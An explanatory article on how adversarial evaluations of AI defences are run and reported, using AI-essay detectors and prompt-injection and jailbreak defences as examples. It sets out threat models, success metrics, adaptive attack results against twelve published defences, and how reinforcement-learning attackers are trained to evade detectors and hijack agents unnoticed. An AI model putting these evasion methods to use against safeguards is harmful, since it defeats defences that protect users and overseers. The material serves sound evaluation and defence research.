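# Testing defences with learned attackers: how adversarial evaluations are run, compared and reported

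## What is being tested, and the terms of a test

An adversarial evaluation tests how well a defence works by attacking it. A defence is any mechanism meant to help a system withstand an attacker, such as a filter on a language model's inputs or outputs, an instruction in its prompt, a training method, or a limit on the actions it may take. Machine-learning researchers adopted these evaluations from computer security and applied them to spam filters in the 2000s, then to image classifiers and later to language models. In some evaluations, the attacker is itself a model that the testers have trained to defeat the defence, usually by reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward).

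The example throughout is a detector that labels each essay as a person's work or an AI's. A detector is a defence that gives every item a score and flags the item when the score passes a threshold. The defender is the university that runs the detector. The attacker is a student who submits AI text and wants it to pass as her own. A harmless bystander is a student who wrote his own essay, which the detector may flag anyway. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, imagines how the bystander's trouble starts, when an instructor pastes a homework essay into a detector and the screen shows "98% AI-generated".

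All of them are easy to find outside the laboratory. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, ran the commercial detector GPTZero over 7,462 applications to an American master's programme that forbids AI help. In the 2025 cycle, it flagged at least one essay from 56% of applicants. Attackers can also buy "humanizers" from companies, which are programs that rewrite AI text so that detectors don't flag it. *Humanized but Still True?* (2026) describes monthly leaderboards that compare 11 to 14 of these programs.

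The risk to bystanders, whose own writing may be wrongly flagged, has changed as detectors have changed. Schnell recounts a 2023 experiment in which Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 English essays written by non-native speakers. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.3% of the essays. Those detectors are now out of date. Isley and colleagues tested two detectors, GPTZero and Pangram, on applicants' essays from before the release of ChatGPT. GPTZero wrongly flagged 0.8% of applicants and Pangram 0.3%, with no sign of a higher rate for international applicants. But some risk remains. *Style as a Confound* (2026) ran 13 detectors on 135,389 pairs of documents from an academic editing service. The scores changed with the style even though the author and content stayed the same, and for 7 of the detectors the change was large enough to matter in practice.

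Much of the research on attacks concerns chatbots and AI agents, and the same terms apply there. A jailbreak is an input by which a user, acting as the attacker, gets a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. A prompt injection is a set of instructions hidden in material the model reads, such as an email or a web page, and meant to divert it from its user's task. The user is then usually the victim. Detectors guard against both attacks by checking the model's inputs or outputs and blocking whatever they flag. The bystander in this case is a user whose innocent request the detector blocks.

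### The parts of a threat model

A threat model states what attackers want, what they know, what they can access and change, and what resources they have. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) explain that a threat model is needed because scientific claims must be falsifiable. If no attacker is specified, the claim "this detector is robust" is either untestable or refuted by the first experiment. For example, an attacker with no restrictions could pay a friend to write the essay, which would defeat the university's purpose but reveal nothing about the detector.

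*StealthRL* (Ranganath and Ramesh, 2026) gives a threat model for exactly the essay detector's situation. Its attacker, also called StealthRL, is a small language model trained to paraphrase AI text until detectors pass it. The attacker's goal is a paraphrase that scores below the detector's threshold. A test of this kind does not cover attacks with the opposite goal, such as a student trying to make a rival's honest essay score above the threshold.

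Permitted changes are harder to define for text than for images, where a tester can rule that no pixel may change by more than a set amount. Ranganath and Ramesh require a fluent paraphrase that keeps the meaning, which they check by comparing embeddings (numerical summaries) of the two texts. *Humanized but Still True?* points out that a changed number or a dropped name can make the text false while barely affecting the similarity. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) passed AI rewrites of published abstracts through a humanizer, and the study's two commercial detectors then missed more than 96% of them. The researchers did not check whether the humanized abstracts kept their meaning, so the result shows that evasion was easy for an attacker free to alter the content but leaves open how hard it is for one who must keep the facts correct.

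Security researchers customarily assume that the attacker knows how the defence works. The defender may keep a small secret, like a cryptographic key, provided that it is easy to replace and that nobody can extract it by querying the system. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) says that a convincing threat model grants the attacker at least the model's architecture, its training algorithm and the ability to query it. Knowledge of the defence can affect how often attacks succeed. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked MELON, a defence against prompt injection. MELON runs the model twice, the second time with a dummy request in place of the user's, and raises the alarm if both runs take the same action. The attack succeeded in 76% of cases when the attacker did not know this design and in 95% when the attacker did.

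Access usually comes in one of three levels:

- **Full internals.** The attacker can read the detector's parameters (the numbers that training has set), watch its internal states and compute gradients, which show how a small change to the input would move the score.
- **Output scores.** She submits an essay and gets the number back.
- **Final output only.** She learns whether the detector flagged the essay and nothing more.

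Researchers call an attack with full internals "white-box" and use "black-box" for the other two levels of access. NIST (2025), the American standards agency, adds "gray-box" for cases in between, such as an attacker who knows the architecture but not the parameters. Results reported under one label can still cover different levels of access. Ranganath and Ramesh call StealthRL a black-box attack, and it had access to the scores of two detectors throughout its training. They then tested it on two other detectors that it had never queried, which is close to what *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) calls "no-box". Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, conclude that nobody can properly interpret an audit without knowing what access the auditors had.

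Carlini and colleagues note that a defence that withstands every white-box attacker also withstands every black-box one, but not the reverse. This holds for the strongest possible attacker at each level of access, but testers run only particular attacks. Nasr and colleagues found gradient-based attacks unreliable against language models and recommend methods that work directly on the text. A failed white-box attack may therefore be weaker evidence of robustness than a failed attack with less access.

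The attack budget covers queries, computation, training runs, attempts and human time. Nasr and colleagues set it high deliberately, to learn whether a defence works rather than how much trouble it causes an attacker. In their view, a defence that a cluster of processors can overcome in 24 hours is not secure in the way a cryptographic system is. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* states that making an attack take ten seconds instead of one does not increase robustness. A large budget can matter even to a university whose students would never rent a cluster for a homework essay, because one company can pay for the computation and sell the result to every student.

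Because so many parts of a test can vary, a success rate means little on its own. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, states that success rates from different threat models cannot be compared directly.

### Scores, thresholds and errors

To turn the detector's score into a decision, the defender must pick a threshold. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of items that should be flagged, here the AI essays, that the detector does flag. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless items, here the human essays, that it wrongly flags. Schnell uses the example of an imaginary detector with a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 5%, applied to 10,000 essays, 1% of which come from AI.

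| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI essays | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Human essays | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| All essays | 590 | 9,410 | 10,000 |

The TPR is 95 out of 100 and the FPR is 495 out of 9,900, yet only 95 of the 590 flagged essays, about 16%, are AI work. If half of the 10,000 essays came from AI, the same detector would flag 4,750 AI essays and 250 human ones, and 95% of its flags would be correct. How much the instructor can trust a flag therefore depends on how common AI essays are as well as on the TPR and FPR, and testing the detector alone can't show how common they are.

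Raising a detector's threshold makes it flag fewer human texts but miss more AI texts, and lowering it does the opposite. When Isley and colleagues also counted GPTZero's "mixed" and lower-confidence labels as flags, the false positive rate (FPR) per essay rose about tenfold. To keep comparisons consistent, testers often fix the FPR first. Ranganath and Ramesh set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 1% of 15,310 human texts, then measured the share of AI texts it still caught. This share is the true positive rate (TPR) at 1% FPR, and it averaged 0.024 across four detectors under StealthRL's attack.

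AUROC does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that the detector scores a random AI essay above a random human one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ordering. In the study by Isley and colleagues, admissions officers judging by eye reached 0.70, with GPTZero's labels used as the ground truth. A detector with a high AUROC can still make poor decisions at a given threshold. Karr and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.98 for Pangram on abstracts from 2013 to 2015 and light AI rewrites of them. At a threshold of 0.5, Pangram flagged none of the originals but missed 36% of the rewrites, because many rewrites scored above the originals but below 0.5.

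The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of test cases in which the attack meets a stated success condition. Ranganath and Ramesh define it as 1 minus the true positive rate (TPR).

Calculating any of these rates requires knowing which essays are AI-generated. Isley and colleagues could estimate false alarms because applicants before ChatGPT almost certainly wrote their own essays. But they could not measure how many AI essays the detector missed, because nobody knows which later applicants used AI. A tester who generates the AI essays knows which ones they are, which is one practical advantage of staging an attack over studying real submissions.

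### Where the attacks come from

The easiest source of attacks is a static attack set, a fixed list that someone collects before testing the defence and does not change in response to it. For the essay detector, it might be a file of AI essays and paraphrases. Anyone can rerun the set, but it tends to make the defence look stronger than it is, since a real attacker would adjust.

A search procedure adjusts its attack by producing variants of an essay, trying them on a detector and keeping the best. One of the rival attacks in *StealthRL* is a simple version that writes four paraphrases and picks the one that a single detector scores lowest, subject to a minimum similarity to the original. Nasr and colleagues built a more elaborate version for prompt injections, a genetic algorithm in which a language model proposes the mutations and the defence's responses guide the next round.

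A learned attacker, or attack policy, is a model whose parameters are trained to produce successful attacks. The training happens before the attack, whereas search starts afresh on every essay. StealthRL trained its policy on 10,000 AI texts in three passes, with eight paraphrases of each text per pass, for a total of about 240,000 scored attempts. After that, the policy needed only one paraphrase per essay and no detector queries. Limiting how often each student can query the detector would therefore hamper search but have no effect on a policy that finished training before term began.

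Human testers are slow and expensive, but they still find attacks that programs miss. Nasr and colleagues held an online competition with more than 500 participants. On a selected subset of scenarios and defences, their search attack succeeded 69% of the time and the humans succeeded 100% of the time. However, the human figure counts a success if any participant broke through, so it compares several hundred people with one algorithm and is a poor measure of a typical tester's skill.

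### Why testers attack

People attack a defence for different reasons. Some want to find faults, and one failure is enough for them. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes this sort of red teaming, in which people attack their own system to expose its weaknesses, as a kind of "existence proof". Others want training data, a large and varied stock of attacks from which the defence can learn. StruQ, a defence against prompt injection, and Circuit Breakers, a defence against jailbreaks, were both trained on such examples. Others want to measure how often an attacker of a stated kind succeeds against the defence, in a form that allows comparison. From here on, the subject is measurement.

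A procedure can be excellent at finding faults but poor at measuring them. A good fault-finder looks where she expects weakness, changes her method as soon as something works and stops when she has an example. Her cases therefore do not represent any population of essays, and the number of tries behind each one differs. More attempts alone can also change the result greatly. Chouldechova and colleagues calculate that an attack with a 1% chance per attempt has about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts. For the essay detector, 1% would be the right figure for a student with one submission and 98% for a student who can resubmit all term and needs a single pass. In the competition run by Nasr and colleagues, participants produced 265 successful attacks against Spotlighting, a defence that marks off the trusted part of the prompt, and 178 against Prompt Sandwiching, which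 repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. These counts show that both defences fail, but not which fails more easily, because that also depends on the number of attempts against each.

Drawing test cases at random would remove the bias, but also the attacker's search for failures. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of catching the failure, while an adversary who looks for it may find it directly. To avoid the bias while still using an attacker, Chouldechova and colleagues propose a threat model that specifies a success criterion, a distribution of attacker goals, and the conditions under which the attacker works, including her resources. In the essay test, the tester would first draw the AI essays by a stated rule and decide what counts as a pass and how many tries each essay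 gets. The attacker would then work on every essay on the list, including those that look hopeless.

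## Adaptive attacks, and why a fixed set of attacks is not enough

An adaptive attack is designed or optimised against the particular defence under test. A student who studies her university's detector and shapes her essay to pass it is making an adaptive attack, whereas submitting paraphrases that got past another university's detector last year would be a static one. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner say that an adaptive attacker starts work after the defender has completely specified the defence, uses knowledge about it, and is restricted only by the threat model. If the defender then changes the defence, an adaptive attacker has to take account of the new version.

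An attack can be strong, recent or automated without being adaptive. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten detectors of adversarial examples, which are images altered so slightly that people see no change but a classifier mislabels them. Their attack algorithm was stronger than the ones the detectors' designers had mostly used. One detector still caught 98.5% of the altered images of handwritten digits when the attacker ran this algorithm without knowing that a detector existed. An attacker who ran the same algorithm on the defended model succeeded every time, and had to alter the images only about 10% more.

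Recent attacks become outdated in the same way. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, found that researchers commonly tested a new defence with an attack that had been adapted to break an older one, without considering how to change the attack. Automation does not make an attack adaptive either, since a program may only replay a list of old jailbreaks. Participants in the competition run by Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks by hand, revising their texts after watching how an AI agent responded.

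### A general-purpose optimiser run unchanged

An off-the-shelf optimiser run against a new defence can be an adaptive attack, depending on where its feedback comes from. If every score comes from the complete defended system, the attack is adaptive because it has been optimised against that defence, even though nobody designed the optimiser to defeat it. The attack is not adaptive if the optimiser works on the undefended model and the tester submits the results to the defended one afterwards. StealthRL, the paraphraser trained on the scores of two essay detectors, was adaptive against those two but not against the two it had never queried.

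Nasr and colleagues use a stricter definition of an adaptive attack, which excludes a generic algorithm that the tester has not changed. The stricter definition makes sense when the attack fails. One of the detectors that Carlini and Wagner studied runs the classifier many times with random parts switched off and flags any image on which the runs disagree. They first attacked it with an objective (the quantity an optimiser tries to raise or lower) of the kind that had beaten earlier detectors. The optimiser had full access to the detector, but the detector still caught 60% of the images because the objective's values varied too much for the optimiser to make progress. Carlini and Wagner then wrote a new objective that rewarded images which many randomised copies of the classifier mislabelled in the same way, and the attack succeeded 98% of the time. Tramèr and colleagues describe a more serious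 fault, in which the objective matches the attacker's goal so poorly that even a perfect optimiser could fail. The failure of an unchanged optimiser is therefore weak evidence for a defence until someone has checked that the objective suits both the defence and the goal, although a success breaks the defence as thoroughly as any other attack would.

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, since no single strategy would have worked on all the defences they studied. Work on language models has since weakened that conclusion a little. Nasr and colleagues used general search and reinforcement-learning methods against most of their targets, and the attacking model did most of the trial and error. But the researchers still chose what to optimise. For each defence they attacked with reinforcement learning, they wrote a separate scoring rule and gave the model the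 methods section of the paper that proposed the defence.

### The worst attacker the threat model allows

Take a defence D and a threat model T, and let A(T) be the set of all attackers that T permits. The defence's vulnerability is the highest attack success rate that any of them can reach:

V(D, T) = max ASR(a, D), over every attacker a in A(T).

A tester can run only a few members of A(T). None of them can have a success rate above V, so each result is a lower bound on V. If three attackers get 5%, 20% and 40% of their essays past the detector, its vulnerability is at least 40% and could be as high as 100%. Carlini and colleagues state the same bound from the defender's side when they say that adaptive attacks give an upper bound on robustness. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) explains that when one attack fails, a stronger one might still succeed.

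The bound holds only if the attacker stayed inside the threat model and the successes are real. An unreliable judge may count failures as successes. The bound is also subject to sampling error, so an attacker who passes 40 essays out of 100 has an underlying success rate of roughly 31% to 50%.

Testers can tighten the bound by pooling attacks. Athalye and colleagues recommend taking the best attack for each image and then averaging over the images, instead of averaging each attack's results and reporting the best average. In the essay test, suppose that out of 100 essays, one paraphraser beats the detector on essays 1 to 50 and another on essays 41 to 80. Their separate success rates are 50% and 40%, but a student with both programs and her own copy of the detector to check the results can get 80 essays past it. Jain, Hartmann and Li, in *Adaptive Adversaries*, pooled three language models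 as attackers against AI agents and found up to 2.4 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best single attacker had found. Even a good attacker can therefore miss many attacks, though the success rate need not have risen as much, because the 2.4 figure compares numbers of distinct attacks.

### The argument against relying on a fixed set

The case against static attack sets has three premises and a conclusion:

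1. To claim that a defence is secure is to make a claim about the worst attacker the threat model permits.
2. A static set is a sample of what past attackers did.
3. The defender could have trained on the set, or designed the defence around it.
4. A low success rate on the set therefore does not support the claim of security.

The first premise is standard in computer security, where people assume that an attacker will look for any remaining gap. Willison (2025), in *Prompt injection*, calls 99% a failing grade in application security for this reason. But the premise doesn't apply to every useful claim about a defence. A university might say only that its detector catches most of the AI essays its students hand in this term. A representative sample of their essays could support that claim if someone knew which ones came from AI. The claim would no longer hold once the students found out what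 the detector misses.

On the second premise, static sets for language models usually contain prompts that worked against some earlier model. These prompts can be much less effective against newer models, as Nasr and colleagues found on AgentDojo, a benchmark that tests prompt injections on an AI agent doing simulated office work. AgentDojo's stock attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, with or without a defence, while the search attack succeeded against the undefended model in 75% of cases. The stock attack's 0% success rate against a defended GPT-5 Mini therefore provides no information about the defence.

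A bigger and more varied set of attacks might cover the strategies future attackers will use, but it is less likely to cover their wording. Nasr and colleagues noticed no strategy among their search attack's successes that was not already in the literature or on the internet. However, Jain and colleagues compared the attacks their models generated with those in existing benchmarks and found cosine similarities of only 0.02 to 0.14, on a scale where identical texts score 1. A defence may therefore block every listed example of a familiar strategy and still let a new version through.

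Jain and colleagues also tried to isolate the effect of adapting. With the same 21 scenarios, attackers, defending models and scoring, the success rate was 0 to 1% when they counted only the attacker's first turn, and 8.3 to 19.0% when the attacker had 15 rounds and could respond to what it saw. Some of that increase may come from repetition rather than adaptation, since 15 independent tries with a 1% chance each would succeed at least once about 14% of the time. The comparison is therefore good evidence that one fixed attempt understates the risk, but weaker evidence that adaptation is the reason.

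The third premise is only that the defender *could* have used the set, and with public sets, defenders have often done something close to this. MetaSecAlign, a language model built to resist prompt injection, learned from a collection of attack examples, as did StruQ and Circuit Breakers. RPO, a defence against jailbreaks, is prompt text that its designers optimised against previously generated attacks. This objection would not apply to a secret set compiled by somebody else, at least until the defender had used scores on it to choose between versions of the defence. But that set would still be a sample of past attacks, so the argument holds without its third premise.

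The conclusion applies only to low attack success rates. Every attack on the list comes from an attacker the threat model permits (or should), so a high rate refutes the claim of security. A low rate rules out those particular attacks, but it is weak evidence that the defence is secure, because many defences later broken by adaptive attacks had also produced low rates.

### What happened to the image defences

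Researchers who defended image classifiers learned over several years that a fixed set of attacks is not enough. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors from seven recent papers. Six were much less effective than their designers believed even when the attacker did not know about them, and attackers who did know evaded all ten. The randomised detector was the hardest to evade. On small photographs it forced the attacker to make changes about five times larger, but people still could not see them.

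A year later, Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. The designers of all nine claimed that their defences resisted attackers with full access to the internals. Seven relied on what the researchers named obfuscated gradients, meaning that the attacker had no useful gradient to follow, although inputs that would fool the defence still existed. The researchers approximated the missing gradients and defeated six of the seven completely and one partly. One of the defences resized and padded each image at random. Its designers had measured 32.8% accuracy under their strongest attack and dismissed a stronger one as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues ran an attack that averaged over the random choices, and accuracy fell to zero.

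Adaptive attacks do not break every defence. Athalye and colleagues could not reduce the robustness claimed for the two defences that did not rely on obfuscated gradients, both of which had trained on adversarial examples. But the quality of the attacks used in training matters. Another of the nine defences combined such training with a coarse encoding of pixel values, and it appeared to keep 80% accuracy because its designers had trained and tested it with a comparatively weak attack. A better attack cut this to 30%, which was lower than the same sort of training achieved without the encoding.

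Tramèr and colleagues report that the share of new defences tested with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all in 2020. They then took thirteen published defences, almost all of which had been tested this way, and broke every one using known techniques and attacks simpler than those in the original papers. This shows that an evaluation labelled "adaptive" may still be a poor one. It does not give a failure rate for defences in general, because they chose the thirteen to illustrate different ideas. Failed attempts to break a defence are also less likely to be published than successful ones.

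### Twelve language-model defences

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr and colleagues, October 2025) repeats the exercise for language models. They argue that evaluation had got worse, because most designers of defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection were testing them with fixed sets of attacks or generic optimisers with small budgets.

The 12 defences tested fall into four classes. Prompting defences add instructions or markers to the model's prompt. Training defences train the model on examples of attacks. Filters are separate detectors that screen inputs or outputs. Secret-knowledge defences run a hidden check that the attacker supposedly cannot anticipate. For example, Data Sentinel instructs a model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the incoming text, and reports an attack if the model does not repeat the key.

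The researchers attacked these defences with gradient methods, reinforcement learning, the genetic search and human attackers. In all four families of attack, the attacker proposes candidates, scores them, selects the promising ones and updates its approach. The genetic search could make up to 800 queries per scenario. For each defence, the researchers picked the automated method they thought most likely to work, and they used gradient methods only on RPO.

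The table compares the static or weaker attack with the adaptive one. The AgentDojo figures are for defences with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the underlying model, except for MetaSecAlign, which is itself a model. The static figures for RPO, Circuit Breakers, StruQ and Data Sentinel come from Willison's transcription of the paper's main chart.

| Class | Defence | Automated attack | Static or weaker attack | Adaptive attack |
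|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Spotlighting | Search | 28% | 99% |
| Prompting | Prompt Sandwiching | Search | 21% | 95% |
| Prompting | RPO | Reinforcement learning | 0% | 98% |
| Training | Circuit Breakers | Reinforcement learning | 8% | 100% |
| Training | StruQ | Reinforcement learning | 62% | 100% |
| Training | MetaSecAlign | Search | 5% | 96% |
| Filter | Protect AI | Search | 15% | 90% |
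| Filter | PromptGuard | Search | 26% | 94% |
| Filter | PIGuard | Search | 0% | 71% |
| Filter | Model Armor | Search | 28% | 90% |
| Secret knowledge | Data Sentinel | Reinforcement learning | 0% | over 80% |
| Secret knowledge | MELON | Search | 0% | 89% |

According to Nasr and colleagues, most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. For example, MetaSecAlign's designers reported 2% on AgentDojo's static attack. That attack succeeded 5% of the time in the rerun, and the search attack succeeded 96% of the time. Several other static rates in the table are well above zero, partly because they depend on the underlying model. The same static attack beat Spotlighting 28% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1% of the time on MetaSecAlign. Nasr and colleagues' paper is inconsistent about Model Armor, giving 0% in the chart and 28% in the detailed results.

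More than 500 human attackers took part in the online competition, which offered $20,000 in prizes across 40 challenges, and together they beat every challenge. On the 29 scenarios used to compare the crowd with the search, the crowd succeeded in 100% and the search in 69%. Nasr and colleagues also compared the search with the three individuals who attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the search did better than the other two. The search had a single run per scenario with no restarts, so it could probably do better than 69%.

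Nasr and colleagues warn that their rates are not comparable across defences, because they followed each original paper's own procedure, and these procedures differ greatly. An attack on StruQ succeeds when the model prints a chosen phrase. The figure for Data Sentinel is the model's average accuracy on the task the attacker switched it to, which isn't really a success rate. The table therefore doesn't show that PIGuard is better than Circuit Breakers.

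Some defences still appear to reduce the search attack's success rate. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, PIGuard lowered it from 100% to 71%, but the agent completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks with PIGuard, compared with 74% without it. On GPT-5 Mini, the attack succeeded 75% of the time without Spotlighting and 47% with it, which seems at odds with the researchers' statement that prompting defences add no robustness. However, they ran the search only once per case and report high variance between runs, so it is hard to know how much of the difference is due to Spotlighting.

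Finally, the 12 defences do not represent every kind, because the researchers left out systems that fix the agent's plan before it reads any untrusted material. Their attack was bound to fail against those systems in most of the chosen scenarios. The paper gives strong evidence that static tests had misled people about these 12 defences, but much weaker evidence that every defence will fail.

### Objections

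One objection is that real attackers are weaker than this. Few students will run hundreds of automated queries against a detector, and a defence that stops casual attackers has some value, as Nasr and colleagues accept for filters. In their competition, for example, 11.1% of participants' submissions against one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded without a defence and 0.4% with MELON. But the evidence from ordinary attackers is erratic. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, 23.8% of submissions succeeded with PromptGuard and 9.3% without it, presumably because of differences in who was trying and what they had already learned.

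The strong attackers also needed less effort than the objection assumes. When the search attack succeeded, it typically took between 13 and 110 queries, depending on the model and defence. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's head of security, expects adversaries to "spend significant time and resources" on prompt injection against ChatGPT's agent (quoted by Willison). A defender who believes her attackers are weaker can say so in the threat model, for example by assuming students with ten tries and no paid humanizer. She still has to test against the strongest attacker who fits that description, and to justify the assumption that students won't have a paid humanizer.

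Others defend static sets as regression tests, which engineers rerun after each change to check that old faults have not returned. This is a good use for them because the inputs stay the same, so a jump in the success rate points to the change in the defence. The test is also quick enough to run every night. Carlini and Wagner likewise accept weak attacks as a reasonable first step. The set has to include some attacks that still work on the undefended system, or every version will pass. It also becomes less useful with each revision, because a saved adaptive attack becomes static once the defender changes the defence. The attacks that Jain and colleagues have released for replay will be useful as regression tests, but they will have the same limit.

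The last objection to a standard based on V, the worst case, is that no defence seems able to meet it, because no tester can try every permitted attacker. For some image defences, a mathematical proof can cover every permitted change to the image, and Athalye and colleagues set aside two defences with such claims. Without a proof, the defender cannot establish V, but she can make a claim that others could refute. Athalye and colleagues give a model sentence for image classifiers, which states the accuracy, the largest change allowed and the attacker's access. Such a claim becomes more credible as capable people try to break it and fail, provided that they know how the defence works and have a realistic budget. The claims for the adversarially trained classifiers of 2018 gained credibility in this way, and the better classifier had an accuracy of 47% under attack.

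## How an attacker is trained

A learned attacker is a policy that maps a task to an attack. For the essay detector, the task is an AI essay and the attack is a paraphrase of it. For prompt injection, the task consists of the action the attacker wants, the user's request and the document that will carry the injected text, and the attack is the injected text. Training changes the policy's parameters so that its attacks earn more reward on average. In language models the method goes back to 2022, when Ethan Perez and colleagues used language models to write questions meant to draw offensive replies from another model, and trained some of those models by reinforcement learning.

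### The objective

The quantity an attacker maximises usually combines success against the defence, a constraint on the attack, and a penalty for drifting from the starting model. For a policy π that began as the model π₀, it is

J(π) = E[S(x, a) + λ·C(x, a)] − β·KL(π, π₀)

where E is the average over tasks x and over the attacks a that the policy writes for them.

S is either 1 if the attack beats the defence and 0 if it fails, or a graded score such as the detector's output. C measures how well the attack keeps to the constraint. In the essay test, C would be the similarity in meaning between the paraphrase and the original. Without C, the policy could get full reward by replacing every essay with the same innocuous paragraph. The tester chooses the weights λ and β.

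The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(π, π₀) = E[log π(a|x) − log π₀(a|x)], where π(a|x) and π₀(a|x) are the probabilities that the policy and the starting model write attack a for task x. It is zero when the two models agree, and it grows as the policy favours texts that the starting model would rarely write. Since the starting model writes fluent English, the penalty discourages gibberish. It also weakens the attacker if the best attacks look unlike ordinary text.

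Testers vary how they train the attacker. *Heads of Security* (2026), a test of a defence against prompt injection, set β to zero. Chen, Zhang and Tramèr (2026), in *Learning to Inject*, added a reward for attacks that let the hijacked agent still finish the user's own task, which would make the hijacking harder to notice.

### One training step

Most of the attackers described here learn by Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method that researchers also use to train models on mathematics. One step goes as follows:

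1. The policy writes a group of attacks for the same task, say four paraphrases of one essay.
2. The tester runs the defence on each of them.
3. A scoring program turns each result into a reward.
4. The program compares the rewards within the group. Each attack's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation.
5. The update makes attacks with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. A cap limits how far one step can move the policy.

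Suppose one of the four paraphrases passes the detector, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0. The mean is 0.25 and the population standard deviation (which divides by four rather than three) is √0.1875, or about 0.433. The paraphrase that passed has an advantage of 0.75/0.433, about 1.73, and each of the others has −0.25/0.433, about −0.58. The update therefore makes the policy more likely to produce the wording that passed and less likely to produce the other three.

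Only the comparison between rewards matters, so rewards of 0.02, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 would give the same four advantages. But if all four paraphrases fail, every reward is 0 and equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the attacker learns nothing from the four queries about how to beat the detector. (A tiny constant added to the standard deviation avoids dividing by zero.)

### Getting a first success

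Against a strong defence, nearly every group may contain no successes. If the starting model beats the detector once in 1,000 tries, a group of 16 contains no success 98% of the time. If it succeeds once in 100,000 tries, 19,200 attempts would contain no success about 83% of the time. The tester would then measure a success rate near zero, although the model might have learned to beat the defence after a single success.

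A few early successes may not be enough for an attacker to learn well either. In *PISmith*, Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026) trained attackers against an eight-billion-parameter version of MetaSecAlign, the model built to resist prompt injection, and tested them on 13 benchmarks. With standard GRPO, the attacker succeeded in 5% of attempts. They found that the policy overfitted to its few successes, so its attempts became similar and stopped producing new successful attacks. They added a reward for varied output, which applied whenever variety fell too low and was stronger when successes were rare, and they gave rare successes extra weight in the update. With both changes, an attacker with the same starting model and training data succeeded in 87% of attempts, so a tester who used only standard GRPO would have badly overrated the defence. Without the variety reward the success rate was 9%,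 and without the extra weight it was 57%.

Another remedy is to grade the failures. An attacker that sees the detector's score already has a graded reward, since a paraphrase that lowers the score from 0.99 to 0.90 is progress. For attackers that see only success or failure, Chen and colleagues built AutoInject, in which a second language model compares each attempt with the best one so far. The reward includes that model's estimate of the probability that the new attempt is better, so two failures can receive different rewards. On the AgentDojo benchmark, AutoInject succeeded in 58% of cases against Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with 24% for the best of six fixed templates. But the second model's estimates are guesses about what might work, and when every attempt fails, the rewards differ only because of those guesses. Dividing the rewards by their standard deviation then magnifies the bad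 guesses along with the good ones.

Testers can also include an easier target in training. RL-Hammer, which Wen and colleagues published in 2025, trains one attacker against an undefended and a defended model together, so that the attacker has some successes from the start. *Heads of Security* trained its attackers this way, each against its main target and an easier second one. Yin and colleagues suspect that what an attacker learns from one target can conflict with what it learns from the other. On their 13 benchmarks, RL-Hammer averaged 48% and PISmith 87%, but against the same defence on InjecAgent, a benchmark of single decisions by AI agents, RL-Hammer reached 98% and PISmith 99%. Chen and colleagues object that a real attacker can rarely put a weaker model into the target's system. That matters less in an evaluation, because a tester who owns the defence can switch it off.

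A warm start improves the attacker before the harder stage of training. *Jailbreak-R1* (2025) first rewards attempts for matching the requested goal and for differing from one another, then applies strict rewards for success. Other testers show the attacker some handwritten attacks, which makes a first success more likely but also steers it towards attacks that people already know.

### Compared with gradients, search and people

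Attacks that compute gradients through the defence need access to its internals. GRPO computes gradients only through the attacker's own model, so all it needs from the defence is an output such as "flagged" or "not flagged". Random steps and blocked gradients, which hindered early attacks on image defences, are therefore less of an obstacle to a learned attacker, although random steps can make its rewards noisy.

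A learned attacker usually makes most of its queries during training, before it attacks a new case. Nasr and colleagues note that GCG, a well-known gradient method, takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to optimise one short string. Search needs fewer, but the total grows with each new case. If a search takes 100 queries per essay and a policy takes 20,000 to train, the policy uses fewer queries overall after about 200 essays. AutoInject is an exception among learned attackers because it trains afresh on each case, with up to 260 queries, so its query use is more like that of search.

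An attacker policy is worth training only if it works on new cases. PISmith's attacker was trained on 100 examples from one question-answering benchmark and still did well on the 12 others, but narrow training limited its success on AgentDojo. Against GPT-5 Nano, an attacker trained only on AgentDojo's office tasks succeeded in 24% of attempts across the whole benchmark, while one with a second source of training tasks succeeded in 52%. AutoInject had reached 11% against the same model, and no fixed template in either study did better than about 2%. These figures don't rank the methods, because the set-ups differ and PISmith's test included some of its training tasks. Still, anyone who had seen only the earlier results would have thought GPT-5 Nano much safer than it was.

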